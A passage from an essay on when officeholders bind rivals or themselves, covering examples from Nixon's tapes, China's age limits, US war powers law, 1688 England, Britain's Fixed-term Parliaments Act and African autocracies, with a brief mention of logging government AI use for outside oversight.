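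How far a right to refuse illegal orders would limit those who give them depends on its wording. An earlier draft from the ministry let soldiers refuse an order that was "clearly illegal". An order to drag legislators out of parliament would meet that test, but an order to board a helicopter for an unexplained destination probably would not. The proposal for civil servants requires only reasonable grounds to believe that an order is unlawful, which would protect an official who made an honest mistake. In Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine Command System*, the opposition legislator Yoo Yong-won argues that a one-second delay can cause deaths in battle and that a vague test of legitimacy could weaken the chain of command. That is a good reason to keep the right narrow and to settle doubtful cases quickly, though few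 orders to occupy a parliament would be as urgent as orders in battle.

The ministry is also considering letting a presidential decree set the detailed procedure for objections. A president who could rewrite the procedure might make objecting so slow or so public that few soldiers would try it, and would then hold much of the power to release.

### When records reach outsiders

Rules that tighten a chief's control can also limit the chief if the records they produce reach someone independent. President Richard Nixon had a recording system installed in the White House for his own use. In 1974 a prosecutor demanded some of the tapes, and the Supreme Court, including three justices Nixon had appointed, unanimously ordered him to hand them over. One tape showed that he had approved a plan to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary, and he resigned sixteen days after the ruling. If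 only his staff could have listened to the tapes, the recordings would have helped him check what his subordinates had told him without harming him.

American inspectors general, the auditors inside federal agencies, are designed to constrain both an agency's staff and its head. Under a 1978 law they report to the head and to Congress, so their findings can help the head control fraud in a regional office or give Congress evidence that the head has misused money. The president can dismiss them, which weakens them as a check. In January 2025 Trump removed about seventeen without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September a federal judge held that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

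Government AI systems could leave much fuller records than human officials do. Forethought points out that AI systems create records automatically and that other AI systems can scan these for suspicious behaviour. It proposes that American law require comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI, treat them as federal records and require automatic warnings to outside bodies such as congressional committees. If the logs stayed within the executive branch, a president could use them to find out which officials had asked a system whether an order was legal.

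Outsiders must also be willing to check the logs. Legislators from the president's own party may not ask for them, because what they found could damage their party. Forethought expects a Congress controlled by the other party to have more reason to ask, and the Republicans' loss of the House may soon test this.

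## Binding rivals, and bargains that bind both sides

A tax inspector who dislikes the ministry's rules can comply, object or leave. A rival has power of their own, such as a seat in the leadership or a majority in parliament, and can use it against whoever makes the rule. An officeholder who wants to restrict a rival therefore needs either something to offer in return or enough strength to impose the rule, and an officeholder that strong can usually avoid being bound by it.

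### An age limit for everyone but the leader

In September 1997 the Chinese Communist Party held the five-yearly congress that renews its leadership. Jiang Zemin, the general secretary, was 71, and his most prominent rival, Qiao Shi, who chaired China's parliament, was 72. According to The Irish Times' *President Jiang gently edges his septuagenarian rivals to one side*, the leaders had apparently agreed in secret that members of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, should retire if they had reached 70. The rule applied to everyone except Jiang. It removed Qiao, General Liu Huaqing and one other member, but spared Li Peng and Zhu Rongji, whom Jiang needed and who were just under the limit.

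The South China Morning Post's *Qiao 'retired' by scheming party veterans* relies on unnamed diplomats for its account of how Jiang stayed in office while Qiao retired. Jiang told an enlarged Politburo meeting that he respected the delegates' wish for younger leaders and was ready to retire himself. Bo Yibo, a party elder whose support Jiang had quietly enlisted, interrupted to say that the party needed unity as well as rejuvenation. The outcome is not disputed, but the newspapers disagree about whether the leaders settled the matter in August or during the congress, and the scene may have been embellished.

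Jiang also kept the rule out of the party's written regulations. Shirk, Miller and colleagues (2002) interpret this as hedging, because Jiang knew that rules could check his own power. An unwritten limit was enough to retire Qiao, and it would be easier for Jiang to set aside later.

As he left office, Qiao told senior party members that Deng Xiaoping, China's dominant leader until the 1990s, had already chosen Hu Jintao to succeed Jiang. Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, thinks this prevented Jiang from giving the post to his trusted aide. Party officials had meanwhile come to expect leaders to respect the age limit. In the summer of 2002 Jiang was campaigning to stay, but in November, at 76, he gave up the party leadership. He kept much of his power by remaining head of the commission that controls the army and by enlarging the Politburo's inner Standing Committee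 to make room for two more allies.

The limit fell to 68 in 2002 and has lasted. *The Hidden Significance and Resilience of the Age-Limit Norm* (2022) examines every congress from 1997 to 2022 and finds that all Standing Committee members past the limit retired, but it identifies no age limit for the head of the party. In 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term at 69 and two other leaders past the limit got Politburo seats, while two Standing Committee members aged 68 and 72 left. The article concludes that the norm survives and that Xi only modified it. That may be right, but a norm that reliably retires the leader's colleagues and does not bind the leader is close to what Jiang designed.

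Fewsmith explains why the Chinese Communist Party's rules could restrain Jiang a little and Xi hardly at all. Nobody outside the party's leadership can enforce the rules, so they held only while rival groups balanced one another. Xi prosecuted powerful opponents, ended the influence of retired elders and filled the leadership with close associates, which left nobody able to hold him to the rules.

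### Congress limits the president

Legislatures more often limit a rival office than a rival person, as the French assembly did when it kept the king's troops at a distance. The United States Congress passed two laws limiting the presidency while President Richard Nixon was losing authority because of Watergate.

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto in 1973, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam and Cambodia. A president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them within 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal requires it, unless Congress authorises the operation. The law also let the two chambers order a withdrawal by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in an immigration case, and most lawyers concluded that such an order no longer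 had legal force. Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain the veto.

Presidents have avoided the 60-day limit by interpreting it in their favour. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities", because American forces faced little risk. Donald Trump notified Congress on 2 March 2026 of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reports that he also told journalists he did not think the law was constitutional, although he promised in his letter to keep Congress informed as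 the law requires.

Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals about the War Powers Resolution* (2026) argues that the ceasefire did not stop the 60-day clock and that the war was illegal. American ships kept patrolling the strait, and PolitiFact notes that occasional fighting continued. The law had some effect on what the president admitted. At a Brookings discussion, the national security lawyer Tess Bridgeman pointed out that Trump's report at the 60-day mark expressly acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February, which was unusual.

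In June 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to join the House in directing Trump to end the war. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, calls this the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces, although both had passed joint resolutions to do so on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) describes the June measure as symbolic and reports the White House's view that it had "no significance". Fighting escalated in July. The House voted again to end the war, but the Senate rejected a similar measure soon afterwards, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). Another attempt in September failed 49 to 50, with four Republicans in favour, as CBS News' *Iran war powers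 measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) reports. Even after the Democrats' victory in the November elections, Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, saw no direct way to end it.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 held up better for longer. Nixon had refused to spend money that Congress had approved, which is called impoundment. In 1972, for example, after Congress overrode his veto of a clean-water law that provided $11 billion over two years, he ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to release only $5 billion. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress. The administration may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session, and must then release it unless Congress has agreed to the cancellation.

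Presidents mostly complied, or broke the act on a small scale, until Trump returned to office in 2025. His budget director, Russell Vought, regards the act as unconstitutional, and Congress's audit office found several violations that year. In late August the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The budget year ended on 30 September, before the 45 days could run out, so the money would expire whether or not Congress agreed. Aid groups sued. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion, because the act probably prevented private groups from suing to enforce it. The act lets the head of the audit office sue, but the office has done so only once, in 1975, and did not sue this time.

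Neither law restricts Congress, but both limit presidents of either party. The Democrats who controlled both chambers wanted to win back the presidency, and when they did in 1976, the limits they had placed on Nixon and his Republican successors also applied to a president of their own party. People accept a general limit on an office more easily when they hold a different one. Such a limit constrains their party only when it holds the presidency, and even then the burden falls on the president, while members of Congress gain influence whoever wins. Several current bills on military AI would likewise limit presidents of either party without restricting Congress.

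The two laws share a weakness. A president cannot repeal them, but can make the first decision about what "hostilities" means or when to send Congress a request to cancel spending. Congress then has to find the votes to object. Legislators from the president's party may choose to give up some of Congress's power rather than embarrass their leader, as most Republican senators did in 2026.

### Congress leaves itself out

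When Congress makes rules for government in general, it can be harder to notice whom they omit. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives anyone the right to ask a federal agency for its records and to sue if the agency refuses. The act does not cover Congress or the federal courts, because the legal definition of "agency" excludes them. A journalist can demand emails about a farm subsidy from the agriculture department but not from the members of Congress who lobbied the department for it.

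The act also lets agencies withhold some kinds of information, such as trade secrets, but these exceptions give them no authority to withhold anything from Congress. So Congress may ask agencies for papers that the public cannot see, but nobody can use the act to request Congress's own papers.

There are reasons to treat legislators differently. Constituents write to them in confidence about illnesses and debts, and voters can dismiss them but cannot dismiss an official in the agriculture department. These reasons would justify exempting constituents' letters, much as the act already exempts medical files, but they do not explain why the whole institution is exempt.

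Congress had often left itself out of employment law too. Its members could require other employers to pay overtime and keep workplaces safe without doing so for their own staff. Republicans promised to end this in their 1994 campaign and won both chambers. The Congressional Accountability Act, passed in January 1995, applied eleven laws on pay, safety and discrimination to Congress. Members gave something up, since their employees could now take them to court.

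They also wrote the enforcement rules. The act set up an office within the legislative branch and let congressional leaders appoint its board. Employees with a complaint had to go through counselling and mediation before they could sue, and settlements came out of public money. After a series of harassment scandals, Congress dropped the counselling and mediation requirement in 2018 and made members repay harassment settlements themselves. It has still not applied the Freedom of Information Act to itself.

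Elster, in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, suggests why an exemption of this kind can last for decades and then suddenly become awkward. Politicians who defend a rule on principle find it hard to drop the principle when it turns against them. A proposal that fits its author's interest too neatly also loses credibility, which Napoleon's senators misjudged in April 1814. The allies who had defeated Napoleon wanted the French nation to appear to choose its next ruler, and the senate offered to speak for it. In return, the senators drafted a constitution in which they gave themselves strong political powers and extravagant economic privileges. The public was so indignant that Louis XVIII was able to discard their plans. Congress's omissions attracted less attention because nobody had to propose them in a speech.

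### Shapiro's reply to Elster

All these examples seem to support Seip's remark that people in politics try only to bind others. In *Ulysses Rebound* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2002), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argued that Elster had concluded too much from such cases. A rule that binds other people may also bind its maker.

A contract is the simplest example. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant who will stay for two years, and the tenant will agree only if the landlord promises not to raise the rent during that time. The landlord would prefer to make no promise, and makes one only to get the tenant to sign, not out of worry about being tempted to raise the rent later. Each side accepts a restriction in order to impose one on the other.

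Constitution-makers are often in the landlord's position, because they need more votes than they have. The minister whose party holds 55 per cent of the seats can pass an ordinary law banning facial recognition by the mayors' police with the party's own votes, and can leave out the national police. If the ban has to go into a constitution that requires a two-thirds majority, the minister needs some opposition members, who will not vote to restrict only their own mayors. They will probably ask for a rule that covers the national police as well, and the minister must then choose between a limit on both sides and no limit.

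Shapiro finds his examples in the American constitution. The delegates who drafted it in 1787 knew that it would take effect only if nine of the thirteen states ratified it, and no group of like-minded states came near that number. The large states wanted seats in both chambers of Congress to depend on population. The small states feared that Virginia and Pennsylvania would then outvote them. The delegates settled on a House based on population and a Senate in which every state has the same vote. Virginia got a national government strong enough to collect taxes and regulate trade, and it accepted that Delaware, with less than a tenth of Virginia's population, would have as many senators. The constitution also bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, so the large states could not take back the power they had given up unless the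 small states agreed.

The clauses on slavery came from bargains of the same kind. Southern states wanted to count enslaved people when Congress allotted seats in the House, and northern delegates objected that the South treated them as property. The convention agreed to count three-fifths of them, both for seats and for dividing certain federal taxes among the states. If there were one seat for every 30,000 people, a state with 300,000 free and 200,000 enslaved inhabitants would have ten seats without the clause. With it, the state's population would count as 420,000, giving it fourteen. In return the state was supposed to pay a larger share of those taxes, but Congress rarely levied them, so the extra seats cost it little.

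Another bargain concerned trade. New England's shipowners wanted Congress to be able to favour American ships by a simple majority, while southern exporters wanted to require two-thirds, because such laws could raise their shipping costs. South Carolina and Georgia also wanted to go on importing enslaved Africans. According to Madison's notes, the two regions reached an understanding. The convention dropped the two-thirds requirement, and Congress could not ban the importation of slaves before 1808. The constitution also prohibited amending that clause until then. Northern states also accepted that people who escaped to them from slavery would not become free and would have to be returned.

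Both sides accepted limits, as one would expect from Shapiro's argument, but the people harmed most had no part in the agreement. The slave-trade clause kept Congress from stopping the traders who landed roughly 40,000 Africans at Charleston between 1804 and the end of 1807. Northern delegates gave up a power to help others, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up one's own liberty. The fact that rivals have bound each other therefore doesn't show that either gave up much.

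Shapiro's other argument starts from the rule of law, the principle that people who make and apply the law must also obey it. Framers who want to restrain their opponents through a constitution rather than by force need judges, officials and the opponents themselves to accept its authority. They cannot consistently invoke that authority against others and reject it when a clause restricts them. On this view, a politician who supported a limit on the presidency only because an enemy was president is still committed to obeying it after becoming president.

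This argument fits the politicians who limited Nixon. A Democratic senator who voted for the War Powers Resolution and later became president would have been embarrassed to ignore it, although embarrassment has not stopped presidents from reinterpreting it. But the argument applies only to people the rule covers. Congress can honour the rule of law and still refuse a journalist's request for its emails, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it.

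### What remains of Elster's view

Elster can accept most of this and keep his claim about motives. Ulysses wanted the ropes, whereas the landlord accepts the rent freeze only because the tenant would not sign without it. Self-binding in the strict sense remains rare in constitutions, even if many constitution-makers end up with less power than they had.

The motive for accepting a restraint also affects what happens later. People who fear their own future choices have a reason to want the restraint to hold, while those who accepted it in exchange for something have a reason to escape it once they have received their side of the bargain. Elster gives an example from 1787, when the large states were to get a House with exclusive control over money bills as part of the bargain over the Senate. The delegates then went back on this, and the final text lets the Senate amend such bills. In West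 Germany's constitutional assembly of 1948–49, the Bavarian premier won Social Democratic votes for an upper house representing the states, in return for concessions that were later all but abandoned.

According to Elster, vote trading is risky in an assembly that meets only to write a constitution. The assembly soon disbands, so a delegate who breaks a promise has little to fear from the delegate who relied on it. Trading is safer among delegates who will sit together in the next parliament and can retaliate there.

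He also argues that some makers never need to bargain. The French assembly of 1791 did not need the king's agreement, and Jiang needed only enough support from party elders. Shapiro shows that binding a rival may require binding oneself. Whether it does depends on how much power the rival has.

### When rivals accept the same limit

Mutual limits seem most likely where neither side can win outright, each expects to hold power some of the time, and each can tell if the other cheats.

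Poland's Round Table Talks of early 1989 show that the balance of strength matters in bargains that bind both sides. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster 1995) describes the talks as very explicit constitutional bargaining. The communist government could not revive the economy or end the strikes without the trade union Solidarity, and Solidarity could not remove a government that the Soviet Union might defend. Each side therefore gave up trying to exclude the other. They agreed that the communists and their allies would keep 65 per cent of the seats in the Sejm, while Solidarity could compete for the rest and for every seat in a new Senate.

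The balance lasted only until the vote. Solidarity won every Sejm seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. The communists' smaller allies then changed sides, and by September a Solidarity adviser was prime minister. The reserved seats remained until the free parliamentary election of 1991, but they no longer protected the communists who had bargained for them. This outcome was good for Poland, but nothing in the agreement would have prevented the communists from breaking free of it instead, which would have been worse.

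Expecting turns in office matters because a limit costs its makers only while they govern and protects them only while they do not. The simplified model of an officeholder's choice, with its illustrative numbers, shows how close the contest has to be. Let the limit cost each side 10 when it is in office, and save it 15 when its rival is. Ignore any gain from being trusted. A side with a chance *p* of governing values the mutual limit at

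15(1 − *p*) − 10*p*.

If each side has an even chance of governing, the limit is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 to both, and they should agree. If one side has a 0.7 chance, the limit is worth 4.5 − 7 = −2.5 to it and 7.5 to the weaker side. The stronger side will refuse unless the weaker one can offer something else. With these numbers, both gain only if each has a chance of between 40 and 60 per cent.

The range depends on how much more each side fears the power in its rival's hands than it values the power in its own. If the limit saved each side 30, they could agree anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent. If it saved only 10, the same amount each side gives up, no deal would be possible. People who regard their opponents as dangerous may therefore find it easier to agree on limits, if they also believe those opponents will sometimes win.

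Undetected cheating destroys the bargain faster than an uneven contest does. Suppose a rival in office can break the rule half the time without anyone noticing. The limit then saves each side 7.5 instead of 15, and at even odds it is worth 3.75 − 5 = −1.25 to a side that intends to keep its word. No odds would make the limit worthwhile for both sides, because each would lose more from it in office than it would gain from it out of office.

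Some breaches are hard to hide. Citizens can see whether an election takes place, and the French assembly would have noticed a regiment on the road. The use of facial recognition is much harder to see. The minister and the opposition mayors might agree that no police force will identify people at public gatherings. But a force could film a march with ordinary cameras, which the agreement allows, and run the recording through the matching software a week later without the marchers noticing. Neither side could rely on the agreement unless an inspector both trusted could examine the other's searches, and the minister, who controls the larger police force, would have to let that inspector in.

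## When officeholders have bound themselves

Rulers have sometimes accepted limits that started at once and covered their own conduct. In the simplified model of an officeholder's choice, the maker prefers a general rule to an exempting one only if the gain *g* is greater than *pc*. A ruler who accepts a limit for the current term is certain to be in office, so *p* is 1 and the gain has to exceed *c*, the full cost of obeying. Some rulers gained loans they would otherwise have been refused. A British prime minister got the votes he needed to take office, and several African presidents with a weak hold on power got a better chance of keeping it.

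### Why lenders distrusted the Stuart kings

James I of England sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. Buyers were paying partly for that promise, because a title that anyone can get isn't worth much. James then sold more titles than he had promised and cut the price, which was £220 by 1622.

He treated lenders much the same way. In 1617 he borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and repaid the principal in 1628. North and Weingast (1989) point out in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Stuart kings knew they would need to borrow again and broke their word anyway.

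A king who hopes to borrow again may still default on his debts. Suppose he owes £110, and being able to borrow in future is worth £20 a year to him. If he values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, his future borrowing is worth 20 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = £180, so he repays. In a war that he may not survive, he cares less about later years. If he values each year at only 80 per cent of the one before, the same borrowing is worth 20 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = £80, so he defaults.

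Lenders can work this out too, so they will charge for the risk or refuse to lend just when the king most needs money. He would be better off if he couldn't default. He needs a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because he would lose by breaking it or is unable to break it. Promising more earnestly won't give him one.

### England after 1688

In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange landed in England with an army and James II fled. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary. North and Weingast argue that the resulting settlement took away the king's power to cheat his lenders. He needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan founded the Bank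 of England, which could not lend to the Crown unless Parliament agreed. In return, Parliament voted enough revenue to run the government, and William could fight a major war against France.

The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40 per cent of national income. Meanwhile, the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders trusted the government more, since a borrower who wants much more money would normally have to pay a higher rate. If lenders could earn 4 per cent in Holland and expected to recover nothing after a default, a rate of 14 per cent would compensate them for a default risk of about 9 per cent a year.

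The rates are only a rough measure of trust, though. In March 1694 the government agreed to pay 14 per cent on one loan and 8 per cent on another, but subscribers to the 8 per cent loan also got the right to found the Bank, which was valuable in itself.

Other economic historians doubt that 1688 made much difference to lenders. Gregory Clark found no sudden fall in interest rates after the revolution and concluded that private property had been secure in England since at least 1600. He also thinks that the higher taxes that followed immediately harmed economic growth. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that government borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected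 property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

This is a serious objection to the interest-rate evidence. The fall from 14 to 3 per cent took nearly forty years, and much else changed in that time, including the return of peace in 1713. If rates across Europe fell too, Parliament's control of the king can't fully explain the British fall.

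Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, defend the importance of 1688 but think North and Weingast chose the wrong evidence. Lenders who expect a king to default may refuse to lend him more at any interest rate, because his promise of 30 per cent is no better than his promise of 10. Once they trust him, he will borrow more, but not necessarily at a lower rate. Pincus and Robinson therefore treat the size of the debt as better evidence than the interest rate. William's wars also made him want to borrow more, so the size of the debt reflects need as well as trust. But the earlier Stuarts had needed money badly too, and had often got it only by threatening lenders.

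### What kept the king within the limits

The new laws themselves may have changed little. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 required only that Parliament meet "frequently", and a statute from the reign of Edward III had already called for a parliament every year. Pincus and Robinson note that the 1624 Parliament had provided for checks on royal spending and that Parliament had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. The economist Peter Murrell examined the main laws clause by clause and concluded that each was either already effective by 1688 or did not survive.

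Parliament did change the king's income, however. English kings had long received the customs revenue for life. James II began collecting it before Parliament had granted it, and warned that supplying him "from time to time only" would be "a very improper Method to take with him". William also wanted it for life, but Parliament gave it to him for four years. He had to keep asking Parliament for money, and it has met every year since 1689.

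This helps answer whether the Crown bound itself. North and Weingast write that its opponents' reforms were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown", which sounds more like binding a rival. William accepted the throne on terms that other people had largely written, as Spinoza's kings did. But he gained a great deal from them, since the Parliament that restricted him also paid for his war. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, cites recent work arguing that by the eighteenth century England was the only European country with both a highly capable state and strong limits on its executive. A king with better finances than James I had little reason to want the old powers back.

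Lenders also had friends in Parliament, particularly in the Whig party. When the rival Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government and set off an international financial crisis. Lenders' confidence therefore seems to have depended on who was governing as well as on the institutions.

A modern British government gave up a power over money with much less of a struggle. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won the general election that ended its 18 years in opposition, the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Until then ministers had set them and could cut them before an election, so investors had reason to doubt any promise of low inflation. The rate on long-term government bonds fell the same day. A government that took the power back would lose this gain just as early, because lenders would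 expect more inflation. The government still chooses the inflation target, and it can overrule the Bank in extreme economic circumstances if Parliament approves the order within 28 days. Later governments of both main parties have kept the arrangement. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that giving an agency more freedom makes people more likely to believe the commitment, but also makes it easier for the agency to use that freedom against the government.

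### An election date in exchange for a coalition

A British prime minister used to be able to call a general election at any time within five years of the last one. This power is valuable because a prime minister can wait for good economic news or call one while the opposition is divided.

In May 2010 David Cameron's Conservatives won 306 of the 650 seats, 20 short of a majority, and he needed the 57 Liberal Democrats to form a stable government. Junior partners often lose support, and the Liberal Democrats had reason to worry that Cameron would call an election at a good moment and govern without them. The coalition agreement therefore included a fixed five-year term. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 set the next election for 7 May 2015. Parliament could hold one earlier only if two-thirds of all members voted for it, or if the government lost a vote of confidence and no government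 won one within 14 days.

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 took effect during David Cameron's own term and removed his power to choose the election date, which he might well have wanted to use. The Conservatives did not have enough MPs to reach the two-thirds majority needed to call an early election by themselves. Cameron accepted the limit because without the Liberal Democrats he might not have had a stable government, not because he doubted his own judgement. A House of Lords committee complained at the time that the bill owed more to short-term considerations than to constitutional principle.

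The limit held as long as the bargain did, and the election took place on schedule. The Liberal Democrats had been right to worry about losing support, and they fell from 57 seats to 8. They had needed the act most, but now had too few seats to do much to defend it.

By April 2017 the coalition behind the limit was gone. Theresa May, well ahead in the polls, asked for an early election. The act gave her opponents a veto, but the main opposition party did not want to look afraid of the voters, and the Commons approved the election by 522 votes to 13.

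In 2019 opposition members did block an early election. Boris Johnson had no majority and was trying to take Britain out of the European Union by 31 October. He asked for an early election three times in September and October and fell well short of the two-thirds he needed each time. Many opposition members suspected that he would use the campaign to leave without an agreement, since under the act the prime minister recommended the exact polling day. After the EU postponed the deadline, Johnson brought in a one-off bill that fixed the election for 12 December. It needed only a simple majority and passed on 29 October by 438 votes to 20.

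So any majority willing to pass another statute could sidestep a two-thirds rule in an ordinary statute, much as Elster found in Poland. Johnson still waited almost eight weeks for his election, because he had no majority of his own for the bill either. The act was a much greater obstacle to a weak prime minister than to a strong one.

Johnson then won a majority of 80. Both main parties had promised in 2019 to repeal the act, and Parliament did so in March 2022, giving the choice of election date back to the prime minister. The new law also barred courts from reviewing how a prime minister uses that power. Each party seems to have cared more about having the power when its turn came than about limiting a rival who won. Rishi Sunak used the power in May 2024 to call a July election, which he lost.

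### Rulers who start weak

Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) studies 46 African countries between 1960 and 2010 to explain why some autocrats accept rules on succession and share important posts while others keep power to themselves. She argues that leaders who begin in a weak position share power because they might otherwise lose it, and that those who begin strong have no need to.

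A weak president may be unable to buy off a rival because he can't credibly promise future payments. In an invented example, with numbers that are not Meng's, the state yields 100 a year, and the president and a rival general care only about this year and next. The general could launch a coup this year but will be too weak to do so next year. If a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.6 × 200 = 120 to him. The president can offer him at most 100 now, and the general won't believe any promise about next year because nothing would then force the president to keep it. If the coup has only a 10 per cent chance, it is worth 20, and the president can easily buy him off.

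The weak president has to offer something that will still be valuable next year. He could appoint the general as defence minister, with his own troops and budget, so that the general remains dangerous enough that the president has reason to keep paying him. Meng argues that institutions restrain an autocrat only when they change the balance of power by giving other leaders access to the state. If a constitution limits the president's terms but leaves him in control of every soldier and ministry, nobody else has the means to enforce the limit.

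Two of her cases are Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. Ahmadou Ahidjo became Cameroon's first president in 1960 without a large popular movement behind him. He gave important posts to other leaders, and the constitution came to name the prime minister as his successor. When he resigned in 1982, the prime minister, Paul Biya, took over peacefully. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had led his country's independence movement and dominated its politics. He created a vice-presidency in 1980, never filled it, and abolished it five years later. When he died in 1993, the prime minister and the president of the National Assembly both tried to succeed him.

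Cameroon's rules did not restrain Biya, who had benefited from them. Ahidjo expected to keep some influence as head of the ruling party, but he and Biya soon fell out, and by the end of 1983 Ahidjo was in exile. Biya abolished the post of prime minister in 1984, although he later restored it. Parliament removed the limit on presidential terms in 2008, and Biya won another term in 2025, at 92. Ahidjo's weakness had led to a clear rule of succession, but Biya had no reason to share power on the same terms once he was strong.

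Meng finds patterns across many countries, but leaders who start weak may differ from strong ones in other ways that matter. Still, her explanation also fits the English case. William was a foreigner with a disputed claim to the throne and an expensive war to fund, and he accepted terms that James II had rejected.

### A court that can punish the ruler

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson explains why even a leader with no rival in the government might want a limit on their own power. He considers a leader who needs supporters to win power. They will fight only if they expect a reward, which the leader will be tempted to keep after winning.

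Suppose a leader promises ten captains £10 each per year. If the captains never meet, the leader can stop paying one of them, save £10 and replace him with somebody who has heard nothing about it, while the other nine carry on fighting. Each captain can foresee this happening to him, so the leader will find it hard to recruit them.

Now suppose that the captains meet regularly at court and would all stop fighting if the leader cheated any one of them. By cheating one captain, the leader would save £10 but might lose the throne. The captains can therefore trust the promise, so more of them will join. In Myerson's model, a leader is better off organising supporters into a court that could bring the leader down than ruling without one.

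This is close to Ulysses's situation, because the leader wants the restraint to be real. The protection is narrow, though, because the captains have reason to punish a leader who cheats one of them but no particular reason to punish one who robs a farmer, and they may be paid out of what the farmer loses. The arrangement lasts only while the captains can find out how the leader has treated the others and can act together. A leader can end it without openly breaking a rule by replacing the captains one at a time with people who owe their careers to the leader. Xi Jinping's treatment of the Chinese Communist Party's leadership, as Fewsmith describes it, had a similar result.

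### Why a limit holds when its maker wants out

Most limits eventually apply to a ruler who wants to be rid of them. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson imagines a popular president who believes, along with most of the country, that a war is vital, and asks why that president would obey a constitutional limit on fighting it. The courts don't settle the question, because judges have no soldiers and somebody has to choose to obey them.

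According to Levinson, commitment through institutions requires that the people given power want what the commitment was meant to protect, and that others let them keep that power. He thinks North and Weingast's study leaves part of this unexplained, since it isn't clear why members of Parliament would protect lenders. Social scientists have proposed several reasons why people tolerate an institution that obstructs them.

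Many people would rather follow a procedure they dislike than fight over which procedure to use. The losers of an election may accept the result if the alternative is civil war. Elections also give the public a shared signal. If a government ignores the result, its opponents all know to resist and can expect others to join them. Myerson's captains rely on the same kind of shared knowledge. But this reason to comply did little to protect the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, because Britain had a familiar older way of choosing election dates and could return to it without risking chaos.

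Politicians may also keep to a limit because they will have to deal with the same people again. This works best if they are patient, everybody can tell whether someone has broken the limit, and nobody knows when their dealings will end. The Stuart kings were not patient enough in wartime to keep to such limits.

Reputation may have been enough to hold José María Aznar of Spain to his promise. When he ran for prime minister in 1996, he promised to serve no more than two terms. Spain had no such limit, and Aznar did not try to put one in the constitution. Estella thinks he chose a political promise over a legal one to leave himself a way out. Aznar did say that he would stand again in extraordinary circumstances, and during the debate over the Iraq war many Spaniards expected him to use the exception. He kept his word, but the doubts ended only when he named Mariano Rajoy as his successor six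 months before the 2004 election. His departure doesn't show how much the promise mattered, because he may have wanted to go anyway.

A different explanation is that an institution can build up its own defenders. People invest time and money in learning to work with it, which they would lose if it disappeared. It can also make its supporters richer or more numerous. Levinson's examples include the American tax deduction for mortgage interest, which homeowners and lenders defend, and the right to vote, since people who have it will not vote to lose it. A policy can also weaken its opponents, as when deregulation left American airlines too divided to campaign for the old rules.

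This explanation fits the cases here. By 1720 the British government owed over fifty times as much as in 1688, and everyone who held that debt had a reason to oppose a default. But the Fixed-term Parliaments Act created no new group that depended on it, and the party it protected nearly disappeared from Parliament. In Cameroon the succession rule gave Biya the presidency, but the other leaders gained nothing they could use against him. Hungary's constitutional court had plenty of defenders, but none that could stop a party with two-thirds of the seats. Four or five cases picked because they are well known cannot prove a general rule, and supporters may have protected some of these institutions because the institutions were already popular.

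Habit may add to this effect, because politicians can stop thinking of a decades-old arrangement as something they might change. The legal scholar Josh Chafetz, replying to Levinson, adds that some people obey a constitution because they believe they are morally obliged to. This is hard to test against the other explanations, because officials who obey from conviction usually also have something to lose by disobeying. The best evidence would come from people who kept to a limit when they could have safely gained by breaking it.

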